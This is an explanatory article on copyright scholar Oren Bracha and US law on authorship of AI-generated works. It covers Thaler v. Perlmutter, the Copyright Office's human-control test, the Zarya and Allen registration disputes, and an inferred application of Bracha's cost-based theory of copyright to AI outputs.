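# Oren Bracha on authorship and copyright in AI-generated works

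## The human-authorship requirement in US copyright law

Oren Bracha is a copyright scholar and legal historian at the University of Texas School of Law. His work bears on whether copyright covers AI output (the text, images or music that a system produces in response to a prompt) and, if so, who the author is. Generative AI has made this a practical question. Bracha denies that machines are authors in the way people are, but he does not decide whether copyright covers what they produce. US law starts from the human-authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only material a human being created.

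### What the Copyright Act protects

Copyright gives its owner exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy, distribute and adapt it. The Constitution lets Congress grant such rights to "Authors" in their "Writings". The current statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression".

Fixation means the work exists in a lasting form, such as paper, canvas or a computer file. A tune hummed once and never recorded has no federal copyright. People rarely argue about fixation in AI-generated works, because a saved image file is plainly a lasting form.

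Copyright requires originality, but the bar is low. The Supreme Court set the modern standard in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a case about copying from a telephone directory. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Brief for Appellees* (2024) quotes the standard's two requirements, that the author created the work independently instead of copying it and that the work shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. The Court also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could earn protection. That rejection matters a great deal to people who spend weeks refining prompts, because their effort alone does not earn them copyright.

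Copyright also covers only expression, the particular form in which a work presents its content, and leaves ideas, facts and methods free for anyone to use. A painter who depicts a cat reading a newspaper can own the specific pose and lighting, but not the idea of a cat reading a newspaper. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Most of the argument about AI is over who turns the idea into expression.

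Works made for hire look like an exception to the human-authorship requirement. When an employee creates a work on the job, the law treats the employer as its author, so a corporation can be the legal author of a work that a person created.

Copyright arises without registration when someone creates and fixes a work, but US authors generally have to register with the Copyright Office before they can sue an infringer. This is why the leading AI cases are challenges to the Office's refusals to register works. Using a machine to make a work has never in itself ruled out copyright. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

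### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a generative AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Judge Millett recounted in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that Thaler applied to register the picture in May 2019. He listed the machine as author and himself as owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". If he had listed himself as the author, the dispute would have been about how much he contributed.

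The Office refused to register Thaler's picture, citing *Sarony*, because no human being had created it. Thaler asked it to reconsider. He agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. He also argued that court opinions from the Gilded Age could not settle a question about computers. After the Office refused again, he made a second request, arguing that companies can be authors under the work-made-for-hire doctrine even though they are not human, so the machine's employer should be able to own its work. The Office's Review Board rejected this request in February 2022, partly because Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract.

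Thaler then sued. In August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The hiring argument failed because the picture had never been eligible for copyright, so there was no copyright to pass to an employer. In court Thaler also argued that he had instructed and directed the system, so a human was responsible for the picture. Howell held that he had given up that argument by telling the Office the opposite.

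The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act never defines "author", so Millett worked out the meaning from the provisions around the word:

- Ownership vests in the author at the moment of creation, which assumes someone who can own property.
- Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- After an author's death, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to end earlier transfers.
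- A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature.
- Unpublished works get protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.

Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

Millett acknowledged that no single item on the list was enough to decide the case. An author need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law barred them from owning the copyrights. Her argument relied on the statute as a whole. If "machine" replaced "author" throughout, the Act would refer to a machine's widow. Her argument is hard to fault as a reading of what Congress meant in 1976.

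Millett's historical argument is a little weaker. The Copyright Office had raised the question of computer authorship in 1966, and in 1973 it wrote into its practice manual that a work must owe its origin to a human agent. Congress then set up a commission on new technology, which concluded in 1978 that a computer is an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs. Millett inferred that Congress had adopted this settled understanding. She acknowledged that the commission's final report came out two years after the Act, though its earlier meetings pointed the same way. The larger problem with the argument is that "inert instrument" does not describe an image generator well.

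Millett's answer on work made for hire depended on the Act's wording, which provides that the employer is "considered" the author. She read this as letting the rights in a human creator's work pass instantly to whoever hired the creator. In her view, a human must still create the work, because a work made for hire has to be a work of authorship.

Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage creation. Millett replied that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI can still seek copyright in what they make with it. She added that if someone builds a machine that does respond to incentives, like the android Data from *Star Trek*, Congress can deal with it then.

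The court held that a machine cannot be the author, not that pictures made with AI have no copyright, so the decision is narrower than many summaries suggest. Millett left open how much AI involvement is too much, noting that the human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". She also did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. If only the statute does, Congress could change the rule. Nor did she decide whether Thaler was the author because he built and used the system, since he had challenged Howell's finding on that point with a single sentence in his opening brief.

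Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2025 (No. 25-449). According to the docket at SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the government first waived its right to respond, the Court requested a response anyway, and the justices denied the petition on 2 March 2026. Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that they did so without comment. The denial leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling standing, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed the human-authorship requirement.

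### The Copyright Office's test

Most people who make pictures with AI want to know how much they must do themselves to count as the author, and have no wish to name the software instead. In March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office issued registration guidance that told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to describe their own contribution. It explained its reasoning at length in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), after an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments.

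The test is human control over expression. Using AI as an aid, such as to remove a crowd from a film shot or brainstorm an outline, does not affect copyright in the finished work. If the system makes the expressive choices, the person has to show enough control over them. The Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not provide that control with the systems generally available in January 2025.

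It reached that conclusion by drawing on older disputes between people. A client who tells programmers what the software should do is not an author of the code, because a description of the desired result is only an idea. But courts have treated the person giving directions as an author when the helper's job was mechanical. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who gave a printer specific directions for a composite map remained its author, since the printer merely transcribed what he had worked out. The question for AI is whether a system is more like the printer or a commissioned artist.

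The US Copyright Office considers the AI system's role much more like an artist's, and it used Google's Gemini for a small demonstration. Staff prompted Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long string of terms for weather, lens and lighting. The picture included the cat, glasses and pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

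According to the U.S. Copyright Office, rewriting a prompt many times does not establish authorship of the output. Each attempt is another roll of the dice, and after *Feist* the effort involved does not count. Picking the best result does not establish authorship either. The legal scholar Daniel Gervais had told the Office that this is like walking into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finding one, which does not mean the visitor painted it.

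Several commenters objected that Jackson Pollock did not control where every drop of paint landed, and that wildlife photographers leave cameras running. The Copyright Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement and carried out those choices with his own body, and that the photographer sets the angle, location and exposure. A work can involve chance as long as a person is mainly responsible for the expression.

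The Copyright Office's refusal to treat prompters as authors fits awkwardly with the 1978 commission's view, described in *Thaler*, that a computer did only what its user directed. On that view, a person typing prompts would look much like the man with the maps and would own the result. The Office denies prompters authorship because current systems do a great deal that nobody directed. The two positions are legally compatible, but together they leave a class of material with no author, which anyone may copy as far as copyright is concerned.

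The cat example shows that the system supplied much of the expression, but it doesn't prove that no prompt could ever supply enough. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, three copyright professors, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Office left some room for this possibility, since better tools might one day give users enough control, though systems that rewrite prompts automatically could reduce that control.

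Meanwhile, people can get protection by other means, such as including their own expression in the work. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI system render it in a photorealistic style. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing still visible in it, excluding the realistic lips, the rosebuds and the lighting. The Office refused to register another applicant's *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI system had reworked in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the original photograph was no longer clearly visible in the output.

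A person can also obtain copyright by creatively selecting and arranging AI output, as an editor does with an anthology, or by making original changes to it. Combining only two or three elements is generally not enough. The image generator Midjourney lets users mark a region of a picture and regenerate just that part, and the Copyright Office accepts that such tools can give users enough control, depending on the case. The copyright covers only what the human added. For example, it protects a film with AI-generated backgrounds as a whole, but not the backgrounds on their own.

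### Zarya of the Dawn and Allen v. Perlmutter

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by Kashtanova with images from Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered it, then began proceedings to cancel the registration when it discovered how Kashtanova had made the pictures. Kashtanova described trial and error with hundreds or thousands of prompts. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one, covering the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures across the pages. It excluded the individual images, although the Office accepted that a person's edits to an image could qualify for protection. Someone could therefore copy a single picture without infringing, but could not reprint the pages.

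Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a state art competition in 2022. That September he applied to register it as sole author, without mentioning AI, but press coverage revealed that he had used Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He asked for variations on one he liked and eventually accepted a result, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with upscaling software. He refused to hand over the prompts, comparing it to giving away a magic trick.

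The examiner agreed that Allen had added some creative authorship and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen declined, the Office refused the application and two requests for reconsideration, and in September 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado. The case is formally about the missing disclaimer, but Allen needed to disclaim the image only if he was not its author, so the court can hardly avoid the question of whether his prompts made him the author.

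On 25 August 2025, Allen asked for summary judgment (a ruling without trial), according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. He argues that the picture expresses his own conception and that the law has long protected lucky accidents. For the second point he cites *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), where an appeals court remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder may adopt the resulting slip as his own. The government replies that the remark was an aside and concerned the engraver's own hand. That seems right, so the passage doesn't support a claim by someone who adopts what another person or a machine has drawn.

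The U.S. Copyright Office based its account of how Midjourney works on the company's documentation, which recommends short prompts and warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. One prompt in the record, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve quite different pitchers. This is good evidence about the tool but weaker evidence about Allen's picture, because nobody at the Office saw what he typed. To make up for this, the government's lawyers claim that a written description of a complex image will always leave out important elements. Taken literally, that claim goes further than the 2025 report, which left open the possibility that prompts might someday be enough.

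The same filing, dated 16 January 2026, contains the Office's latest statement of its test: an author must "conceive and execute the expressive elements of a work". Its argument does not cover AI models released from early 2025 onwards, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole, so a government win would settle little about the newer tools.

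The Office meanwhile keeps registering hybrid works, which combine AI output with human contributions. In January 2025 it counted hundreds of registrations for works incorporating AI material, and a year later it counted thousands for works created using AI. It receives roughly half a million applications of all kinds each year. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office and is the defendant in both lawsuits, remains in her job while she contests her dismissal by the Trump administration. The Supreme Court refused in mid-2026 to let the administration remove her for now, as Law360 reported in *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*.

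Law360's case page for *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no ruling as of June 2026. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court could only send his application back to the Copyright Office for reconsideration, not order it to register the picture.

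## What Bracha has said about machines as authors

Bracha's main article on generative AI, *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024), is about infringement. He argues that copying works solely to train a model does not infringe copyright, and neither does imitating an artist's general style. He mentions machine authorship only in passing, mostly in footnotes and in about a page of the introduction. His remarks are cautious and easy to overinterpret.

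### Statements in the Harvard article

In the article's second footnote, Bracha explains that by "creative machines" he means only machines whose output some people will value much as they value human work, and will accept as a substitute for it. He does not mean to give machines "a status equivalent to that of human authors". Nor does he assume that they are moral or legal agents, or that they are responsible for their output in the way people are.

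The footnote is a disclaimer about vocabulary. Bracha declines to assume that machines are authors, but he doesn't argue that they can't be, and he offers no reasons that a court could use against a claim like Thaler's. The footnote also doesn't address whether a machine's user might be an author even if the machine isn't.

Bracha is similarly careful with the word "expressive", which matters more because copyright protects expression. Someone could reason that if AI output is expressive, copyright must cover it. In a later footnote he says he uses the word in "a narrow technical sense", meaning that people can enjoy the output as they enjoy other texts, images or music. He adds that he is not claiming it came from a creative process, or a creating agent, equivalent to a human one.

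His account of how a text model works is just as deflationary. When a user asks for a short story about alienation in modernity, the system treats the request as the start of a sequence of tokens (the small units into which it breaks text), guesses the most probable next token, and repeats this until the sequence is complete. The user may recognise the result as the story she wanted, but Bracha describes it as nothing more than a series of probabilistic guesses. The Copyright Office starts from a similar picture when it denies that people who only write prompts are authors, but Bracha draws no conclusion about ownership from it.

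Authorship is the main topic in only one passage of the introduction. Bracha recalls that the first copyright questions about generative AI were mainly about authorship and rights, which he finds unsurprising because copyright has been preoccupied with the individual author from the beginning. He mentions the holographic Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* and the idea that machines, or the people operating them, might hold rights. He then remarks that generative AI soon turned out to be "no more a 'romantic author' than humans are" and moves on.

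The romantic author is the image of an individual who creates something wholly new from his or her own mind. Bracha thinks nobody works like that. People and machines both learn from earlier works, but this dependence is easier to see in a machine because developers have to train it on other people's works before it can generate anything.

The last three words of Bracha's remark extend to people what would otherwise sound like a criticism of machines alone. The remark removes one popular reason for looking down on AI output, that models only recombine what they were trained on. But it isn't a reason to call a model an author, because copyright doesn't require anyone to create from nothing.

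In his discussion of artistic style, Bracha calls AI output "an information good that is itself a work". He is discussing infringement there, and contrasting output, which people will look at or read, with training copies, which nobody will. Output can infringe the copyright in someone's picture because people can enjoy it as a picture. Whether the output has a copyright of its own is a separate question, since a pirated copy of a novel also infringes but gives the pirate no copyright in it. This phrase is the one most likely to mislead, because the Copyright Act protects "works of authorship" and calling output a "work" can look like a concession that it qualifies.

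Two pages later, Bracha defines a work as a discrete information good, or "an expressive package as created". He cites "Copyright's Atom", an unpublished manuscript he wrote with the legal scholar Talha Syed. He doesn't specify who or what must create the work.

Bracha asks who is responsible for an output only when the output infringes. He says the hard part is working out who is directly responsible and which other companies in the supply chain might also be liable. The answer doesn't settle who owns the output, since a user could be liable for an infringing picture without being its author.

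### Hybrid works

Bracha says more about works that people and machines make together. He sees signs that the market will not divide neatly into human and machine products. Creators can use AI for parts of a project, combine the output with their own contribution, and save much time and money. When he discusses employment, he suggests that AI may serve as a tool for human creators instead of replacing them, especially where machines "do not completely take over expressive agency".

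That phrase is the closest he comes to the Copyright Office's question about who controls the expression. It suggests that a person can keep some agency and hand over the rest. But he uses it while asking whether AI will put script writers and graphic designers out of work, and he does not say how much agency a person must keep to count as an author, or which parts of a hybrid work copyright would cover.

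He also mentions businesses that sell or license copies of AI-generated and hybrid goods. He is describing how the market works, and a licence doesn't necessarily mean that somebody owns a right in the output, because companies can charge for access by contract whether or not a copyright exists.

Bracha is similarly hopeful about hybrid creation in *Generating Derivatives* (April 2024), an article on the right to make adaptations of a work. He writes that AI can empower human creativity, either inside productivity tools or through hybrid models. In his first footnote, he cites a September 2022 New York Times story about Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an AI-generated picture that had won an art prize. He cites it to show that the technology has reached the cultural field, and doesn't ask who the picture's author was.

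In the Harvard article, Bracha worries that AI produces new works within established patterns, and asks where the next Impressionism or hip-hop would come from if machines took over much of human creative work. These doubts about machine creativity concern culture and are not a theory of authorship. Most human pictures don't start a movement, and a picture doesn't have to start one to be original in the legal sense.

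### What the article leaves open

Bracha proposes no test for authorship in the Harvard article, and he doesn't say whether the user, the developer or nobody owns an output. In a footnote, he lists eleven works on computer authorship, published between 1969 and 2021, but doesn't side with any of them. He does not mention *Thaler*.

Bracha could have discussed the early rulings. The draft that Sprigman (2024) reviewed in *Upsetting Conventional Wisdom Of Copyright Scholarship In the Age of AI* is dated 24 September 2023. Judge Howell had ruled against Thaler the month before, and the Copyright Office had already issued its registration guidance and its decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*. Bracha also had a year to revise, since the final version appeared in the journal's Fall 2024 issue and cites manuscripts dated as late as 29 September 2024.

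The Copyright Office's report on copyrightability and the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler* both came out in 2025, too late for him to discuss. His silence about Howell's decision is best explained by his choice of subject, and is not evidence that he agrees or disagrees with it.

The discussion of the draft also stayed on infringement. Sprigman, one of the professors who favour authorship for detailed prompts, devoted his review to training copies. Bracha posted a five-point reply under the review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. He defended his argument about training copies and did not discuss authorship.

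### Bracha's history of American authorship

Bracha's remark about romantic authors has a longer argument behind it, which he made sixteen years earlier in *The Ideology of Authorship Revisited* (2008). There he disagreed with a group of historians who held that the romantic image of the author had come to dominate copyright by the end of the eighteenth century and still shapes it. One of them, the literary historian Martha Woodmansee, wrote that the law protects a creation only if it is the unique, original product of a unique individual's mind. Bracha replied that no lawyer would make that claim about a field in which people litigate over telephone directories and the first owner is often a corporation. He thought the romantic image dominates how people justify copyright, but that the rules have never rested on it directly.

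Copyright law was already far from the ideal of authorship in 1790. A few years earlier, the poet Joel Barlow had told Congress that nothing belongs to a person as completely as the works of his own imagination. Congress nonetheless gave authors much the same right that printers had held before them, a right to print and sell copies of a map, chart or book. Bracha notes that the new law had no originality requirement.

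Courts took up originality in the 1820s, when accused infringers began to argue that the works they had copied did not deserve protection. Some judges agreed. In *Clayton v. Stone* (1829), the court denied copyright to a price list because it was a product of industry and not of learning. In *Jollie v. Jaques* (1850), Justice Nelson said that "a mere mechanic in music" could adapt an existing tune, as had been done to make the polka in that case. In 1867 a federal court in California refused to protect a stage show that it thought consisted mainly of women "in novel dress or no dress".

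Justice Joseph Story took a very different view. In *Emerson v. Davies* (1845) he wrote that every book borrows, that Virgil took much from Homer, and that even Shakespeare drew on the knowledge of his day. He left it to buyers to decide whether a book was any good. Story's approach won, and Bracha follows it to *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a circus poster and made originality almost no obstacle to protection.

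Bracha attributes this partly to commercial interests. Publishers relied on textbooks and dictionaries, and later on dime novels, which might not have passed a demanding test. Photographers and advertisers wanted protection too. Ideas about government also changed, and judges became less willing to decide which works deserved a reward when the market could decide.

As judges required less originality, they praised it more. In the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), the Supreme Court struck down the first federal trademark statute partly because it protected marks without requiring originality. The Court treated originality as a limit on Congress's power under the copyright clause. Bracha thinks the praise helped hide the gap between the rule and the romantic story used to justify it.

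What copyright protects also changed. In the 1850s a court held that an unauthorised German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did not infringe, because Harriet Beecher Stowe's right extended only to her own words. Congress gave authors control over translations in 1870. By then legal writers were describing the "work" as an intellectual essence that stays the same in any language or form, an idea that suited publishers who wanted the profits from translations, abridgements and stage versions. As protection spread, judges insisted more firmly that ideas remained free. In Bracha's account, the modern concept of a work, which people now apply to AI output, is largely a product of the nineteenth century.

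Early judges usually gave ownership to whoever had made the work. Bracha describes an 1821 case, *Binns v. Woodruff*, in which a man had paid craftsmen $4,000 to design, draw and engrave an ornamented Declaration of Independence. He registered the copyright and sued an alleged copier, but lost because he had invented neither the design nor the arrangement. In *Atwill v. Ferrett* (1846), a theatre manager who had commissioned an opera adaptation did better, but only because he had been deeply involved in creating it.

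The two cases resemble today's arguments over prompts, since one man ordered a picture and another took part in making the work. The resemblance is limited because the court in *Binns* applied special statutory wording for engravings.

After the middle of the nineteenth century, courts began to favour employers, and the Copyright Act of 1909 made them the owners of their employees' works from the start. Bracha considers this the sharpest break with the idea of the romantic author. For employees, he says, copyright had again become a publisher's right. Some justified the change by describing the corporate employer as if it were a creative individual.

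This is a problem for anyone who defends the human-authorship requirement by appealing to individual genius. American judges stopped using genius as a test long before computers existed. Photographs are now a standard subject of copyright, although Bracha notes that many people at first regarded photography as a mechanical process with little creativity. Calling AI output mechanical or derivative therefore doesn't settle whether copyright covers it.

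The history is less useful to someone who wants the law to recognise a machine as an author. In each of these cases people had made the work, and the parties disagreed about whether it was original enough, how far the right reached, or who owned it. Employer ownership gave the right to someone other than the creator, but the creator was still human. This fits Judge Millett's reading of the work-made-for-hire rule in *Thaler*. Bracha is also explaining where the rules came from, and a rule that served publishers' interests may still be a good one.

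The *Trade-Mark Cases* bear on a question that Millett left open, whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. The Court said in 1879 that the writings Congress may protect are "founded in the creative powers of the mind", and it objected that a trademark needs no "work of the brain". Taken literally, those phrases favour a constitutional requirement, but the Court was explaining why a business symbol is not an author's writing, and the cases did not concern machines. On Bracha's account, judges of that period celebrated originality most when they were enforcing it least, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the wording.

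## What Bracha's theory of copyright implies for AI outputs

Bracha has a detailed theory of what copyright is for, and it bears on whether AI output should be protected. The conclusions about outputs in this section are inferences from that theory, and Bracha has not drawn them himself.

### Expression, cost and access

The theory starts from what Bracha calls the spillovers principle, which holds that copyright is deliberately restricted to expression and gives the owner only limited control even over that. Everything else of value in a work stays free for all, even when it is worth far more than the expression. If Newton had held a copyright in the *Principia*, he could have stopped people from reprinting the book but not from using his laws of motion.

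No section of the Copyright Act states this principle. Bracha sees it as the common purpose of many separate rules and traces it to the start of modern copyright. English printers' rights had earlier served state censorship, but the Statute of Anne of 1710 declared a new aim, the "encouragement of learning". Private control over books can also hinder learning, and defenders of copyright answered that worry by insisting that the right covered copies and left knowledge free. In *Millar v. Taylor* (1769), Justice Willes said that a man who learns from an epic poem how to write his own is free to do so. Bracha relies on the same principle to argue that training copies and imitations of an artist's style do not infringe.

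On this theory, authors need copyright because published books are cheap to copy and copying is hard to prevent. An author who spent months writing a book therefore has to compete with copiers who didn't bear the expense of writing it. Copyright solves this appropriability problem by letting the author charge more than a copy costs to make, and so recover the cost of writing.

Once the price covers the cost of creating a work, stronger exclusion brings no further benefit. It shuts out readers who would pay something but not the owner's price, and it hinders later authors. A poem does not wear out when more people read it, unlike a common pasture, which too many animals can ruin unless someone controls its use. Bracha concludes that copyright should not aim to give owners the full value of their works, even if licensing cost nothing.

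Bracha and Syed argue in *Beyond Efficiency* (2014) that lawmakers should give an owner no more pricing power than it takes to get the work made. If several rules would achieve that, lawmakers should choose the one that shuts out the fewest users.

### A worked example

To see how this applies to AI, suppose a novel costs $30,000 to write, mostly in the author's time, and 10,000 people will buy it. To recover that cost, the author must make $3 on each copy beyond the expense of producing and delivering it. If that expense is $1, the author must charge at least $4, while a copier can charge $1.50 and still make money. An author who expects to be undercut may never write the book.

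If an image costs 10 cents to generate, someone who copies it saves 10 cents. If 10,000 people use the image, the person who generated it needs a thousandth of a cent from each of them to break even. People will keep generating such images with or without copyright. If this image were copyrighted and its owner charged $5 for a licence, someone willing to pay $2 would go without it, and the fee would not have led to any new picture.

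The case for protecting raw output is therefore weak on Bracha's theory. The harm from protecting it might be small too. Bracha and Syed point out that works compete with partial substitutes, so a copyright seldom amounts to a monopoly. Few people will pay $5 for a picture of a sunset when they can generate another for 10 cents. Having to find out who owns a picture before reusing it might be a bigger problem. Still, even a fairly harmless right needs some justification, and recovering the 10 cents spent on generating a picture is a weak one.

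The appropriability problem can return with a hybrid work. Suppose a writer spends $2,000 worth of her time writing and laying out a short illustrated book, and $4 on forty generated images. With 1,000 buyers, she needs about $2 a copy above the cost of copying, and almost all of that is for her labour. Someone who copies the whole book has no such expense to recover. Copyright in the text and arrangement would let her recover the $2,000, and leaving the images free would put only $4 at risk. The Copyright Office reached much the same division in *Zarya of the Dawn*, but based it on who controlled the expression rather than what the expression cost.

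When the labour goes into prompting, cost favours copyright protection but control does not. If the time Jason Allen spent on *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* was worth $2,000, someone who copies the picture saves $2,000, just like someone who copies the illustrated book. This gives Allen an argument for copyright that the Copyright Office's test does not allow.

The argument isn't conclusive, because spending time or money on a work isn't enough to earn copyright on Bracha's theory either. A telephone directory may be expensive to compile, but its facts are not expression. Allen's picture is a better candidate because people look at it for enjoyment. Someone relying on Bracha could more easily defend copyright in a picture that took weeks of prompting than in one that took a single short prompt.

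### The cost of building the system

In a footnote to his discussion of style, Bracha accepts that building AI systems has considerable fixed costs. But he says that with enough users to share those costs, each new work is still far cheaper than one a person makes. If a system cost $1 billion and produced 20 billion images, the fixed cost would be 5 cents an image, which fits within the price of 10 cents.

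Bracha does not ask whether developers need copyright in outputs to recover the fixed cost of building a model. His theory suggests that they don't, as long as they can charge for using the system. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can exclude anyone who doesn't pay, which a novelist can't do once the book is out. Copying a finished image doesn't give someone the ability to make new ones. A rival who copied the model itself would avoid the fixed cost, but copyright in the images would be an odd way to deal with that separate problem.

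All this depends on outputs staying cheap to produce. If a studio spent $30,000 on computing to generate a film with almost no human work, a copier would save $30,000. The appropriability problem is the same whether the money went on electricity or on a writer's time. The theory therefore supports only the weaker claim that cheap machine-made works don't need protection, not a rule that machine-made works never do.

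### Low cost and expressive value

Copyright doesn't set its terms work by work, so a low production cost doesn't by itself rule out protection, even for a 10-cent image. Bracha and Syed explain that uniform rules for a whole category give some works more protection than they need and others too little to get made. A holiday snapshot, for example, gets copyright even though it costs almost nothing. Lawmakers could treat raw AI output as a separate category, but courts and officials would have to be able to recognise it, and people don't always disclose their use of AI, as Allen's application shows.

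Bracha is also wary of changing what copyright covers to suit a new technology. He rejects the argument that the law should start protecting style because AI has made it so easy to imitate. In his view, the subject matter rules, which decide what kinds of things copyright covers, are a permanent structure, and an exception made for AI would spread to other fields. A special exclusion for AI output would also change those rules for the sake of a new technology, though it would narrow copyright rather than expand it. He mainly fears that owners will press for ever broader rights, so he might object less to an exclusion, but his theory doesn't require one.

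If anything, Bracha's account of expression makes AI output look like something copyright could cover. In his reply on Jotwell, he described copyright's subject matter as "expression and expression only", and his article explains that a copy matters when people can get at the expression and enjoy it. If a lander on the dark side of the moon printed a poem that nobody would ever see, the printout would be irrelevant to copyright. Whether people can read and enjoy the poem does not depend on who wrote it.

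Elsewhere Bracha describes works of authorship as "well defined expressive bundles such as a novel, a painting, or a sculpture", again without mentioning a maker. He even treats the requirement of minimal creativity as mainly another way to separate expression from other material. If so, a judge could apply the requirement to a picture by looking at it, and a generated picture might pass.

The obvious weakness of this reading is that Bracha was working out what people may take from existing works. Nearly all of those works had human authors, so he had no reason to say that an author must be human. His caveat about the word "expressive" is another reason for caution. His focus on the audience does not exclude machine-made material, but that is far from an argument for including it. Even if a generated picture is the kind of thing copyright can cover, lawmakers could still have little reason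 to protect it.

### Protecting human creators

One defence of the human-authorship requirement has nothing to do with the cost of making a picture. If only human work can have copyright, publishers and studios have a reason to keep hiring people. Bracha takes the fears behind this seriously and separates three of them:

- **Livelihoods.** AI may eliminate the jobs of graphic designers, script writers, video editors and sound engineers.
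- **The value of creating.** Making things is worthwhile for the people who do it, apart from what anyone will pay. It is also an acquired taste, so people with fewer chances to practise may never come to want it.
- **Deep innovation.** New artistic movements grow out of a large community of people practising an art. Demand won't reliably produce them, since they break with the tastes that buyers already have.

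He thinks copyright is the wrong tool for all three. It deals with the copying of particular works, whereas AI threatens to displace people by making new works more cheaply. He notes that even if we ignore what an artist spent developing a style, the machine will often still produce the next picture in that style for less.

Copyright also works through the market, and these fears are about what an efficient market would do. Bracha says that using copyright to obstruct AI is like breaking machines in the early industrial period. He would prefer that governments regulate or tax AI and support human creativity directly, though he doesn't work out how.

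Bracha is arguing against people who want to expand the law of infringement. Applying his argument to the human-authorship requirement is an inference. His point that copyright is the wrong tool carries over, but his warning about rights spreading to other fields does not, because refusing copyright to AI output doesn't give anyone a new right.

Suppose a magazine can pay an illustrator $500 or generate an equally good picture for 10 cents. If the generated picture has no copyright, rivals can reprint it, so the magazine will hire the illustrator only if exclusive use of the picture is worth at least $499.90 to it. That might be true of a cartoon character it plans to use for years, but not of a picture beside a recipe. In the recipe's case, the lack of copyright hurts illustrators, because others can reuse the generated picture for free. Denying copyright to generated pictures may therefore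 save some jobs, but only haphazardly, and it does little for amateurs or the next artistic movement.

None of this refutes the statutory argument in *Thaler*. Judge Millett relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, and a court may not ignore the text just because the policy reason for a rule is poor. Bracha observes that courts have long applied limits that the statute doesn't mention, such as the requirement that an infringing copy be substantially similar to the original. But those limits narrow owners' rights, so they are not precedent for creating a right that the Act doesn't provide.

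### Derivative works and section 103(a)

A hybrid work can also lose protection under section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any part of a work that uses copyrighted material unlawfully. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to prepare derivative works, such as translations or film versions, so this rule can apply to an unlicensed derivative.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI developers have argued that every output is an infringing derivative of the works in the training set. If courts agreed, section 103(a) could deny copyright protection to any passage or picture that came from a model, even if a person had carefully reworked it. Bracha does not discuss section 103(a), but his view of derivative works would largely prevent that result.

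Bracha compares a model to a melting pot. All the training works contribute to an output, but nobody can trace a feature of it to any one work. He argues that an output is an infringing derivative only if it contains protected expression from a particular work and is substantially similar to that work. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court rejected the claim that every output infringes, because the plaintiffs had not identified any output that resembled their books.

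Bracha would go further and narrow the derivative right to a right of adaptation. It would cover recasting a whole work, or a main part of it, in a new medium, which for him includes another language. Most outputs would fall outside this right, but he describes two cases that would fall within it. In one, a user pastes in a copyrighted poem and has the system translate it. In the other, a user asks for the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" in French when the English text was in the training data.

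If the user then added an original introduction to the unlicensed translation, section 103(a) would deny protection to the translation but not to the introduction. An output that closely copied a picture in the same medium would infringe the ordinary right against copying, and section 103(a) would also apply to it.

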